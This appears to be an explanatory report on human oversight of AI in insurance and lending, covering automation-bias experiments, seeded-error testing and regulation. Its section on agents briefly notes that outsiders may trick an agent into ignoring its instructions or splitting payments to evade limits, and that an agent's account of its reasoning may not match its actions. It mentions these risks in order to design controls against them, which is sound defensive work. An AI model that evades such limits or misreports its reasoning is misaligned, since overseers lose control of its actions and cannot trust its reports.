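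An insurer that can afford only one reviewer has options that are more honest than a four-minute review. It could limit the model to proposing 4,800 refusals a year, which one person can review at 20 minutes each, and have handlers assess the other claims as usual, though that also takes staff. Where the law permits automatic refusals, it could instead tell customers that it uses them and offer a proper human review to anyone who asks. However, this leaves the customers least likely to ask with no protection.

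### Overseeing AI agents

AI agents make the choice harder because they take many steps to complete one task. Suppose the insurer builds an agent for windscreen claims that reads the claim, checks the policy, asks for a missing photograph, books a repairer and pays the invoice, taking 20 steps in all. If each step is right 99% of the time and errors occur independently, only about 82% of claims go through without an error. Staff who approve only the payment could miss an earlier mistake. If they had to approve every step, 100 claims a day would require 2,000 approvals, and they would probably approve many of them without reading them.

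Longer tasks make this worse because a person can't check the equivalent of many hours' work by glancing at the result. Mills cites estimates from METR, a research organisation, of the software tasks that leading models can complete alone about half the time. In March 2024, these were tasks that would take a person about 4 minutes, and by February 2026, 12 hours.

The first control is therefore a limit on what the agent can do. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, divide an agent's authority into the data it may access, the inferences it may draw, the tools it may use and the actions it may take. They point out that ordinary access controls cover only the data. The windscreen agent might be allowed to read motor policies but not medical files, estimate repair costs but not a driver's state of health, and book repairers but not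 change bank details. It might be allowed to pay up to €500 per claim and €20,000 per day.

The daily limit matters because someone who finds a way to fool the agent could submit hundreds of small claims. The €500 limit should apply to the whole claim, or the agent could pay an €800 invoice in two parts. Software outside the agent has to enforce both limits, because the agent may fail to follow an instruction in its prompt, or an outsider may trick it into ignoring the instruction.

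Approval points should come just before steps that are hard to undo or bad for the customer. For windscreen claims, these include paying more than €500, paying a new repairer for the first time and closing a claim without payment. The person approving needs a good log that shows how the agent reached that step. Darapaneni and colleagues recommend a record that runs from the source data to the recommendation, decision, action and effect, with an entry for each handover between agents. The agent's own account of its reasoning can't replace this record, because it may not match what the agent did.

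Agents also need a stop control that works in the middle of a task. If IT security cuts off the agent, 40 customers might have a repairer booked and nobody to pay the bill. Staff can use the log to find where each claim stopped and finish it by hand. The insurer should also add an automatic cut-off, for example if payments in one hour reach three times the normal level, since the agent could spend a lot of money before a person notices.

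The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) set out its expectations on 24 November in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Albu (2026) writes in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that firms should be able to show that they understand how much autonomy their systems have, the resulting risks, and the controls needed to manage those risks in real time and under stress.

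O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* that the FCA also wants limits on agents that act for consumers. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) describes separate guidance in which the regulator tells consumers they can approve each transaction or let an agent act within limits they set in advance. Consumers therefore face the same choice between approving and monitoring as firms do, but they usually have less time and no compliance department to help them.

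Insurers will have to deal with these agents even if they build none. Albu reports that firms should work out how to recognise a customer's agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do and how the customer can get help. For example, if an agent accepts €1,800 in full settlement of a €2,400 repair, the customer may have authorised it to settle the claim or only to send in the photographs.

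Freshfields' *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports the Mills Review's prediction that firms will probably ask a person to confirm each step of a transaction if they cannot allocate responsibility for losses caused by outside agents. That would remove most of the convenience of having an agent. An insurer could instead accept documents and appointment times from an agent without further checks, and ask the customer to confirm personally before it accepts a reduced settlement or pays into a new bank account.

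## Testing whether human reviewers catch errors

The imaginary insurer pays underwriters and claims handlers to review its models' recommendations because it assumes people will notice when a model is wrong. Researchers have tested that assumption in well over a hundred experiments and found that reviewers often miss errors they could have caught using the evidence in front of them. An insurer can run similar tests on its own staff.

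### How wrong advice affects experts

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, leads to two kinds of mistake. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI security auditors that also summarises research on people, calls them errors of commission and omission. An underwriter makes an error of commission by confirming an unjustified refusal because the model recommended it, and an error of omission by overlooking a heart condition because the model didn't flag it.

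Some of the clearest figures come from medicine. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The AI product did not exist, and a real one that was wrong on 30% of scans would probably not stay in use for long. Still, the result suggests that insurers should not assume senior underwriters will be unaffected by an AI's errors.

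Language models can mislead experts too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. The 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which about 70% of them did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half the doctors received the original recommendations, and half received versions with deliberate errors in three cases. Average scores were 85% with the original recommendations and 73% with the flawed ones.

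No group in this trial worked without AI, so some of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than following bad advice. But the errors lowered scores even though the doctors could use other sources and knew that the model could be wrong.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested a much larger group on a task closer to office work. They asked 2,784 online workers to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The workers believed an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had chosen them and planted errors. Workers caught 82% of errors such as a mistyped digit, about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, and only 31% of errors they needed to understand the reporting rules to spot.

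An experienced claims handler knows the policy much better than these workers knew emissions accounting, but many of a claims model's worst errors are probably of the kind the workers found hardest. In the water-damage case, the model misinterpreted "corrosion", although every word it read was in the plumber's report.

The size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A firm therefore can't assume that reviewers in its claims department will catch the same share of errors as reviewers in a hospital.

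### Experiments on lending and hiring

*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) reports an early experiment in which online workers made predictions about loan applicants and criminal defendants with help from a model. Almost every way of presenting the model's advice made the predictions more accurate. But the workers could not judge their own accuracy or the model's, and they did not rely on the model more when it performed better. They also responded to its advice in racially biased ways. None of them were loan officers or judges, so professionals might have behaved differently.

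The European Commission's Joint Research Centre later tested professionals in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). It first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for work, and decided how much borrowed money to return. The researchers then trained models on the results to predict who would perform well.

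They then asked 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals to choose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of these applicants. The professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had performed. One group had no AI, and another had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The last group had a "generic" AI that used both, strongly favouring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate.

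The professionals were just as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Without AI, they had tended to favour women. The fair AI removed this preference but did not reduce bias over nationality. The generic AI led them to discriminate against women instead, and also against Italians.

The professionals often ignored the AI, so Gaudeul and colleagues did not blame automation bias. Even when the AI gave one applicant a much better grade, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI's grades. A discriminatory model can therefore influence the overall result even when its override rate is high.

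The experiment only roughly imitated banking, because the professionals chose between strangers online for a few euros and had no loan files. In follow-up interviews, 13 of them described putting their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. A head of compliance therefore should not accept an underwriter's signature as proof that a decision was fair.

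### Whether people and models do better together

Single experiments can be unrepresentative, so it helps to combine them. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. The same researchers' *AutoAnalysis* (2026) covers 420 papers on generative AI, with almost no overlap with the earlier study. The results below are in standard deviations, so 0.5 means the average result improved by half the typical spread between results.

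| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI, against the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Person with AI, against whichever did better alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI usually helped people, but people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. AI agents found and read the papers for the 2026 analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Relatively few of the experiments had tested the AI alone, so there is less evidence for the combination doing worse than for AI helping people. But the earlier analysis, which the researchers did by hand, also found that the combination did worse.

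The 2024 analysis found that people and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better at the task, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one set of experiments, an AI identified 73% of fake hotel reviews correctly, people managed 55%, and together they reached 69%. With photographs of birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the combination reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

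For an insurer, this means a review adds most when the reviewer has information the model lacks. A claims handler who phones the plumber can correct the model, but an underwriter who overrides a good mortality prediction on instinct will probably make it worse. The underwriter may still be needed for reasons other than accuracy. The law gives some customers a right to have a person consider their case, and most of these experiments did not measure whether anyone listened to the customer.

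In nearly all of the 2024 experiments, the AI gave advice and the person made the whole decision. The 2026 analysis found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although this is only a correlation. The life insurer could try dividing the work by letting the model estimate the risk of death while the underwriter checks that the medical reports are complete and that the model has read them correctly.

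### Green's argument against oversight rules

Green (2021) drew a more radical conclusion from the earlier research. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, he surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents and argued that most of the evidence contradicts their main assumption, that people can reliably correct algorithms. Worse, he argued, the policies make faulty systems look acceptable. An agency can adopt a model it doesn't trust, point to the official who reviews its output, and blame that official when something goes wrong.

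One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing. The court worried about errors and bias in such scores, so it required warnings and relied on judges' discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that he would have received the same one without the score. Green replied that a score that changes nothing is useless, and that a court that doubts a score's accuracy should not let judges use it until it improves.

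Green also criticised guidance from European and UK data protection authorities under which a decision may count as solely automated if reviewers agree with the algorithm too often. This seems to reward disagreement, even though people often override algorithms that are right. He thinks an agency should improve or stop using a model that needs frequent correction.

Others reply that better design can fix the problem. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) offers a framework for planning oversight and applies it to an AI that scores job applicants' video interviews. Before deciding how to oversee the system, the designers write down its task, the risks to applicants, the outcomes that matter and how much the AI does by itself. Some reviewers have also done well in real jobs. Green himself acknowledges that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were able to override many of a risk model's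 errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examines this example.

Green is right that a rule requiring human review is no evidence that the review works. He goes too far in treating failure as almost inevitable, since the later meta-analysis found that people improved on the AI's results in tasks where they were better than the AI. Both sides could accept the position of ZEW (2023), a German economic research institute, that firms should not rely on human oversight if tests show it fails to prevent harm.

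Green wanted public agencies to produce evidence that their oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and to submit that evidence for democratic approval. An insurer has no democratic approval process, but its chief risk officer can require the same evidence before a launch.

### What helps reviewers

Firms often add explanations to help reviewers spot errors. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a test of this with 306 people who decided whether loan applicants were creditworthy. Some explored the AI's reasoning on a dashboard and others questioned it through a chat window. Both groups relied on the AI too much, and a chat window powered by a language model made this worse. The researchers suspect the explanations gave people an illusion of understanding.

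Results on explanations are mixed. They made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis, but in the 2026 one they were associated with larger improvements over people working alone. The format may explain some of this. In radiology, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* found that step-by-step reasoning helped doctors most, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task alone. An explanation that points to the relevant line in a medical report is therefore more useful than a chart showing how much weight the model gave to age.

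Another approach is to make reviewers record their own judgment before they see the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this reduces over-reliance, but it doesn't eliminate it. Everyone in the loan experiment by He and colleagues judged each applicant first, and many still relied on the AI too much. They might have done even worse without that step, since the experiment had no group that skipped it. Recording a judgment first also takes longer, so the insurer might require it for life-insurance refusals but not for small repair bills.

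There is less evidence on workload. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, describes earlier research on time pressure as inconclusive. None of the experiments described here tested a limit on cases per day, so a firm that sets one has to check its effect.

There is better evidence that the effort required to disagree affects reviewers. Beck and colleagues made half their workers type in the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. These workers rejected fewer figures than the others and missed more errors, but they also made fewer unnecessary changes. A small bonus for the most accurate workers had no clear effect. An insurer that requires a written reason for every override should therefore also require one for every agreement.

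Warnings about specific cases look more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained errors in three cases. Half the doctors saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings from three other language models. They scored about 8 percentage points higher than the other doctors, with a plausible range of 1 to 14 points. An insurer could similarly use a second model to rate the first model's recommendations, but a green light would be dangerous if both models misread "corrosion".

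Training and feedback may also help if they concern the particular system. In an experiment cited by He and colleagues, a tutorial on an AI's limitations reduced over-reliance, whereas the doctors in Pakistan still made mistakes after 20 hours of more general training. Professionals in the Joint Research Centre study complained that they never learned whether their decisions, or the AI's, had been correct. An insurer can show its handlers which of their past decisions customers successfully appealed, but it would also need to show them mistakes that nobody appealed, or they would learn only about the mistakes that customers complained about.

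### Why an override rate misleads

Many firms already record how often reviewers change the model's output. Suppose a model decides 10,000 cases and gets 500 wrong. Reviewers correct 200 of the errors (40%) but also wrongly change 190 of the 9,500 correct outputs (2%). The override rate is 3.9%, which the firm might take as a sign of careful review. But 300 of the original errors remain and the reviewers have added 190, so the total has fallen only from 500 to 490.

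The same override rate could come from much better or much worse reviewers.

| Reviewers | Errors corrected | Correct outputs wrongly changed | Override rate | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 350 | 40 | 3.9% | 190 |
| Typical of the example | 200 | 190 | 3.9% | 490 |
| Poor | 50 | 340 | 3.9% | 790 |

Beck and colleagues call a missed error undercorrection and an unnecessary change overcorrection. A firm needs to measure both, which requires knowing the right answer in at least some cases.

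The value of the reviews also depends on how accurate the model is. If the firm improves the model so that it makes only 100 errors, the same reviewers will correct 40 and wrongly change 198 of the 9,900 correct outputs, leaving 258 errors instead of 100. The reviews were barely worthwhile with the old model and now do more harm than good, even though the reviewers work just as they did before.

A single count of errors gives them all equal weight. If the 40 corrections restored life cover to people the model had wrongly refused, and most of the 198 mistakes were small overpayments, the reviews might still be worthwhile. The firm should therefore count wrongful refusals, wrongful approvals and wrong amounts separately.

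Setting a target for the override rate would be a mistake. Reviewers can meet it by changing decisions at random, and *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) describes a field experiment on loans in which too much disagreement with the algorithm made decisions worse. The rate is still useful as a warning sign. If it falls from 4% to 0.5% in a month when the model has not changed, the claims director should find out why.

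### Planting known errors

A seeded-error test gives a much better idea of what reviewers catch. The firm places cases with known wrong outputs in the normal queue and counts how many the reviewers correct.

The life insurer's underwriters decide about 6,000 cases a year in which the model recommends a higher premium or a refusal. Suppose the insurer plants 60 wrong recommendations among a year's cases, and the underwriters catch 36, or 60%. With so few planted cases, the measured catch rate depends partly on luck. The standard error is the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 60, or about 6.3 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far in each direction, from roughly 48% to 72%.

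If the model makes 300 real errors among those 6,000 recommendations, a catch rate of 60% means that the underwriters miss 120 of them, with an interval of about 84 to 156. That is precise enough to show that the reviews miss many errors, but not to detect a modest improvement. If the underwriters catch 42 of 60 planted errors the following year, the apparent rise from 60% to 70% could easily be chance. The insurer would need about 240 planted errors to halve the width of the interval.

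The test is even less informative about individuals. If five underwriters each receive 12 planted errors, one who catches seven might have a true catch rate anywhere from about 30% to 80%. Managers should not use such results to rank or discipline staff. If they do, underwriters may start rejecting anything that looks like a test.

The interval also accounts only for chance, not for planted errors that were too easy to catch. A firm that plants only typing mistakes could report a catch rate of 82% when its staff would catch only 31% of errors that require judgment. The best source of test errors is the model's own past mistakes, with details changed so that staff don't recognise them. The firm should report the catch rate for each type of error, and include both wrong approvals and wrong refusals if staff review both.

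Planted errors should also be rare. When half the recommendations are wrong, as in the trials with doctors, reviewers may become more suspicious than they would be at work. One planted case in a hundred is unlikely to change how underwriters review cases. Underwriters should know that the insurer runs such tests, but not when, and the tests should run during normal workloads, including the busiest weeks.

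The insurer should also plant some correct recommendations from closed files, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every error. It needs a reliable way to remove test cases before they trigger a letter or payment. If the test uses real medical files, the data protection officer should advise whether the insurer may reuse them and how to disguise them.

### Reviewing cases without the model's answer

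Planted errors test only for mistakes that somebody has thought of. To find others, the insurer can have a second underwriter assess a random sample of cases without seeing the model's recommendation or the first underwriter's decision. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement between reviewers can exaggerate the quality of their work if they all saw the same suggestion.

Suppose the insurer draws 400 cases. The underwriters who saw the model's recommendation agreed with it in 392 cases (98%), while the second underwriters, who didn't see it, reached the same answer as the model in 352 (88%). The model probably influenced about 40 decisions. Its influence may have improved them, since its recommendations may have reflected something the second underwriters missed. A senior underwriter should read the cases where only the second underwriter disagreed with the model and decide which answer was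 right.

Underwriters would disagree on some cases even without a model. The insurer can measure how often by giving some of the cases to two underwriters who both work without the model's recommendation. If they disagree with each other on 12% of cases, a 12% rate of disagreement with the model is less alarming.

*Stuck on Suggestions* describes a more direct measure of automation bias, which firms can use if reviewers record a judgment before seeing the model's answer. The firm counts how often a reviewer was right at first and then changed to a wrong answer after seeing the model's. If underwriters judge 50 planted cases correctly at first and then switch to the model's wrong answer in 10 of them, the insurer knows that the recommendation caused those 10 mistakes and that more medical training would probably not prevent them.

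All of these measures need an agreed right answer, which is hard to reach when the question is fairness. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that EU discrimination law relies heavily on context and judges' intuition, so it can be hard to prove that a model improperly influenced a reviewer. The head of compliance, who chooses the insurer's measure of fairness, should also record cases where the experts could not agree.

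### Time per case and results by customer group

Time per case is easy to measure but is a weak indicator of accuracy. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, workers spent an average of 54 seconds on screens with a wrong figure and 55 seconds on screens with a right one. Workers who spent longer overall caught more errors once the researchers allowed for other differences, but they also changed more correct figures. Recorded time can also include time not spent reviewing, such as when an underwriter leaves a file open during lunch.

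Very short review times are more informative. If a file contains a 14-page medical report and the underwriter closes it after 40 seconds, the underwriter has not read the report. The insurer should track the share of files that staff close in less than a plausible minimum time, because an average can hide these cases. It should also check whether that share rises late in the day or near the end of the month.

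The insurer should also compare overrides between groups of customers. Suppose the motor model treats two districts alike, referring 2,000 drivers from each to an investigator, but handlers cancel 240 referrals (12%) in the first district and 160 (8%) in the second. That difference is too large to be plausibly due to chance. It could be justified if the model made more mistakes in the first district, and blind reviews of referrals from both districts would help to show whether it did.

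A seeded-error test can examine more directly whether handlers correct errors equally often for different groups of customers. The insurer creates pairs of claims that contain the same deliberate error and differ only in the name or address, then sends the two claims in each pair to different handlers. If handlers correct the error more often for one group of names, other differences between the claims cannot be the reason. The insurer also does not need to collect customers' ethnicity.

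### Who should run each test

| Test | Who runs it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate and time per case | Claims or underwriting quality manager | The business has the data and can respond quickly |
| Seeded errors | Head of validation | A team leader might warn staff or choose easy errors |
| Blind second review | Head of validation chooses the cases; experienced staff from another team assess them | The work needs both independence and expertise |
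| Results by customer group | Head of compliance, with help from data scientists | Compliance is responsible for discrimination |
| Check on the tests themselves | Internal audit | Audit can judge the tests independently because it doesn't run them |

The data protection officer should advise on all of these tests, since they also involve monitoring employees. The actuaries need the results because better reviews change what the insurer pays. In the earlier example, the larger insurer's model wrongly proposes refusing 720 claims a year worth €2,500 each. If its reviewers learn to catch 70% of these errors instead of 40%, the insurer will pay another 216 claims a year, worth €540,000.

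The claims or life director should set the minimum acceptable catch rate before seeing any results. If reviewers fall below it, the director can give them more time, improve what they see on screen or require them to record their own judgment before seeing the model's recommendation, and then repeat the test. If they still miss too many errors, the insurer should stop counting the review as a safeguard and restrict what the model may recommend. For the life model, that could mean sending every applicant with a complicated medical history to an underwriter who works without the model.

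## Human oversight in underwriting and lending

An underwriter can correct a model's mistake only if they see the application. Many firms decide most applications by computer before anyone reads them, so even excellent reviewers achieve little if they are sent the wrong cases.

### From application to decision

*When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) describes how lenders in the United States usually process car loan applications. Dealers send customers' applications to lenders electronically, and a computer compares each one with the lender's criteria, such as the applicant's credit score, debts relative to income, and the size of the loan relative to the car's value. The computer approves people with clean records and steady finances, and refuses those with bad records or heavy debts. It refers the rest to a credit analyst because the terms fall outside the limits for automatic approval or because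 the data are incomplete or inconsistent.

The analyst cannot see everything behind the computer's recommendation and assesses the application separately. He or she can approve it, refuse it, or approve it on conditions, such as a larger deposit, a cheaper car or a guarantor. An applicant may have a low credit score because of a bankruptcy six years ago but be in good financial shape today. An analyst can take that into account, but nobody does if the computer refuses the application automatically.

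Lenders differ widely in how much of their underwriting they automate. Khoei found that Capital One and Ford Credit automated almost all their car loans, Nissan's finance company underwrote more than half by hand, and Fifth Third Bank underwrote all of them by hand. These shares barely changed between 2018 and 2022, even though the technology improved a great deal.

Life insurers often call their automatic route "accelerated underwriting". It offers healthy applicants cover quickly, while everyone else goes through the traditional process, with medical reports and perhaps a blood test. Applicants who lose the fast route can wait weeks, though they have not been refused cover. New York's insurance regulator expects insurers to tell applicants within 15 days that they will not get accelerated approval, and why, according to *NYDFS Adopts Circular Letter on the Use of AI in Insurance* (Alvarez,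 Baysinger and colleagues at the law firm Willkie, 2024). Insurers must also give applicants a way to check the data behind the decision, which matters if the insurer has confused them with somebody else.

At the imaginary insurer, underwriters decide the 6,000 applications a year for which the life model recommends a higher premium or a refusal. They need enough freedom to depart from its recommendations, and several studies of real lenders show when that freedom is useful.

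### When discretion adds information

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports an experiment with 428 companies that sell goods on credit. All of them used scores and suggested credit limits from a model run by Credit2B, a credit-information company. In November 2018 the researchers gave a random half of the companies an on-screen slider, which they could use to raise or lower a customer's limit if they had information the model lacked. The other half saw the suggested limit as before, and neither group knew about the experiment.

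The companies with the slider moved further from the model's suggestions, though they did not lend more overall. Over the next two months, they had a 13% larger reduction in late payments than the control group. The improvement came mainly from private customers without social media accounts, about which the model had little data. The slider made no detectable difference for listed companies or for private ones with social media accounts.

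Even the control group had some freedom to ignore the suggested limits, so the experiment compares two levels of discretion, rather than people with a machine. Two months is also a short time to judge credit decisions. But the pattern is consistent with lenders using real knowledge. One file recorded a customer's promise to pay eventually because the supplier had offered generous terms from the start, information that no credit model would have included.

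A Chinese small-business lender let an AI model make lending decisions alone until mid-2023. After regulators capped interest rates, the model refused so many applicants that the company hired loan officers to make the final decisions. The officers read the AI's report and usually meet the applicant online for about 30 minutes. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied about 18,500 loans that the officers approved in 2024. The AI had recommended refusing 61% of them.

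Officers added more profit when their notes contained information that was hard to put into a model, such as a son's willingness to help with repayments or the story behind a lawsuit. But on average, their terms earned less than the AI's would have, by about 0.5% of the amount lent. The officers did better on 52% of loans, but a few very bad results pulled the average down.

The AI's profit is an estimate, because nobody knows how borrowers would have behaved on its terms. For loans the AI recommended refusing, Chen and colleagues mostly assumed that the company would have lent anyway, on the terms the AI suggested. The study is therefore better evidence of whether officers set good terms than of whether they were right to overrule a refusal.

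Human underwriters may also notice sooner than automated systems that economic conditions have changed. Khoei compared about 180,000 car loans from the finance companies of Nissan and Volkswagen, where the chance of automated underwriting jumps at certain credit scores. Borrowers just above and just below these scores are otherwise similar. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, automated and human underwriting produced similar default rates. Afterwards, automated loans were 3.6 percentage points more likely to default within a year. Human underwriters seem to have responded to the crisis by approving smaller, shorter loans.

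The direction of this result is more believable than its size. Only 0.3% of all the loans in the comparison defaulted within a year, so an effect of 3.6 percentage points is suspiciously large, even though it applies only to borrowers whose route depended on the cut-off. Khoei also found that lenders using both methods sent only slightly more loans to human underwriters during the pandemic, probably because they could not find enough of them. A firm that wants underwriters to take over in a crisis therefore has to employ them beforehand.

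### When discretion adds error or bias

In the largest experiment, a computer outperformed human underwriters. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) studied a big US car lender that randomly assigned about 2 million applications to a computer or to human underwriters. About 140,000 became loans. The computer's loans earned 10.2% more profit and were 1.6 percentage points less likely to default. They also carried interest rates 0.44 percentage points higher, so part of the lender's gain came from charging borrowers more.

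The computer's advantage over people was larger on complicated cases. In the journal version, Jansen and colleagues report that people and the computer had similar results on simple, low-risk loans. This fits with the slider experiment if a complicated case differs from one with missing information. People struggle to combine twenty numbers that the computer also has, but they can help by finding a fact it lacks. A firm should therefore refer an application to a person because information is missing or contradictory, not merely because the calculation is hard.

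Incentives also distorted the underwriters' decisions. The lender imposed stricter conditions on risky borrowers whose loans exceeded 125% of the car's value. Underwriters competed with other lenders for the dealers' business, so they had a reason to approve risky loans just below 125%. After three years, the computer's loans in this range had a default rate 8 percentage points lower than the underwriters'.

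The Chinese loan officers had similar weaknesses. They added less profit when they had personal connections to the borrower or to the colleague who brought in the application, and when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues. They also did worse during the busiest hours, just before dinner, and late on Fridays, when they may have been trying to meet weekly targets. In July 2024 the company began to count default rates explicitly when evaluating officers. Personal connections then hurt their performance less, but fatigue and difficult cases hurt it more, perhaps because the officers had more to think about.

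Sometimes an apparent error is a decision to accept more risk in return for sales. In the slider experiment, companies with more discretion had worse payment results on customers that many suppliers were competing for. But their total orders also rose much more than the control group's, so they may have accepted the extra risk to win sales. A credit model that predicts only late payment cannot account for the value of those sales. The firm should decide how much risk it will accept for them, since an underwriter with a sales target will probably accept too much.

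Encouraging staff to question a model can still help. In the field experiment that ASU News describes, encouraging loan officers to evaluate the AI's recommendations critically made their decisions more accurate and fairer. The life insurer could encourage its underwriters to look for missing facts. It could also keep sales targets out of their pay and check whether their decisions change towards the end of the week.

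### When one AI checks another

Firms can also help underwriters by removing more errors before a case reaches them. In *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique*, Roy and Singh (2026) built a system for insuring small and medium-sized businesses. One AI agent reads the documents and drafts a recommendation. A second agent, told to act as a sceptical reviewer, checks every stated fact, looks for broken rules and tests the draft against an imagined scenario. The first agent then revises its draft once, and an underwriter makes the decision.

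In one case, a restaurant stated on its application that it served no alcohol, but the attached menu listed cocktails. The first agent missed the contradiction when it worked alone, but the critic caught it.

Roy and Singh tested the system on 500 cases that experienced underwriters had already decided. Adding the critic raised agreement with the experts from 92% to 96%. The share of cases with invented or unsupported statements fell from 11.3% to 3.8%, and the number of risky businesses the system would have wrongly accepted fell from 18 to 5. The benefit was greatest in complex cases, where accuracy rose from 85% to 93%.

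These are good results for the critic, but Roy and Singh did not measure whether underwriters catch the remaining errors, so the results do not show how well the whole arrangement works. They treated the experts' decisions as correct by definition, so the human accuracy of 100% is an assumption. The system cuts the underwriter's work from about two hours to between 5 and 10 minutes, which leaves little time to read the original documents.

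Without the critic, the system would make 80 errors in 1,000 cases. If underwriters caught 60% of them, 32 would remain. With the critic, the system would make 40 errors, but if underwriters came to trust it so much that they caught only 20%, 32 would still remain. An insurer that adds a critic should therefore repeat its seeded-error test to see whether its underwriters have become less careful.

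Both agents used the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they may miss the same things. In one case, neither fully recognised that a daycare centre on the premises triggered a special rule. Roy and Singh describe their figures as an upper limit on real performance, because the cases came from a prepared dataset and not from an insurer's daily work. They found no seriously misleading fabrications in the 500 cases with the critic, but a sample of that size could plausibly contain none even if the true rate were 0.6%.

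They did not test whether the system treats groups of customers differently. A critic that examines one application at a time would have trouble detecting such differences, and so would an underwriter.

### What no single file can show

An underwriter can correct one applicant's premium without changing the rule that produced it. Suppose the life model's vendor releases an update that wrongly treats any record of a prostate test as a sign of illness, even if the test was routine and the result normal. An underwriter who notices can offer one man standard terms, but the model will keep recommending higher premiums for other men until somebody changes it.

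An underwriter may well not notice that the model treats men and women differently, because each file looks reasonable by itself. Suppose an insurer has 20,000 annual applicants, half men and half women, and the model recommends a higher premium or refusal for 33% of the men and 27% of the women, or 3,300 men and 2,700 women. If five underwriters share these 6,000 files equally, each receives about 100 a month, of which about 55 concern men. That split could easily be chance, or it could mean that more men had applied. The underwriters cannot check whether more men applied because they never see the 14,000 applications that the model accepted.

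The figures for the whole insurer are much clearer. In an average month, the model recommends worse terms for about 275 of 833 men and 225 of 833 women. If it were equally likely to do so for either sex, a gap that large would appear in fewer than one month in a hundred.

The men might have had more serious illnesses, so the gap does not prove that the model is unfair. An actuary can check whether illness explains it. Compliance has to decide whether any remaining difference is lawful, because EU law has barred insurers since 2012 from charging different premiums on the basis of sex. The data protection officer advises on which personal data the test may use. An underwriter reviewing a single file cannot do any of this work, however much time the insurer allows.

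### New York's test for unfair discrimination

New York's Department of Financial Services set out how insurers should do such testing in Insurance Circular Letter No. 7, which it adopted in July 2024. The letter covers underwriting and pricing that use AI or outside consumer data. According to Alvarez and colleagues, it differs from other US rules by expecting insurers to show that a system does not discriminate unfairly before they use it. The assessment has three steps:

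1. The insurer checks whether the system has disproportionately bad effects on a legally protected group, compared with similar customers outside it. If not, the assessment can stop there.
2. If it does, the insurer looks for a legitimate and lawful reason. Without one, it must change the system and start again.
3. If there is a good reason, the insurer searches for a less discriminatory method that would still meet its business needs. If it finds one, it should switch and test again. If not, it can continue, but must repeat the search at least once a year.

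The third step is the most demanding because a variable can predict risk and still be a bad choice. If two versions of a life insurance model predict deaths equally well but one produces a much smaller gap between groups, the insurer should use the version with the smaller gap.

Insurers should also test regularly after launch and whenever they make a material change. The letter sets no numerical limit for an acceptable gap, but according to the law firm Alston & Bird, it names some measures, including the adverse impact ratio, which divides one group's rate of favourable results by another's. In the example above, 67% of men and 73% of women get standard terms, so the ratio is 0.92. US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a rough warning sign. An insurer that relied on this threshold would miss the prostate-test error, which is a good reason to use more than one measure.

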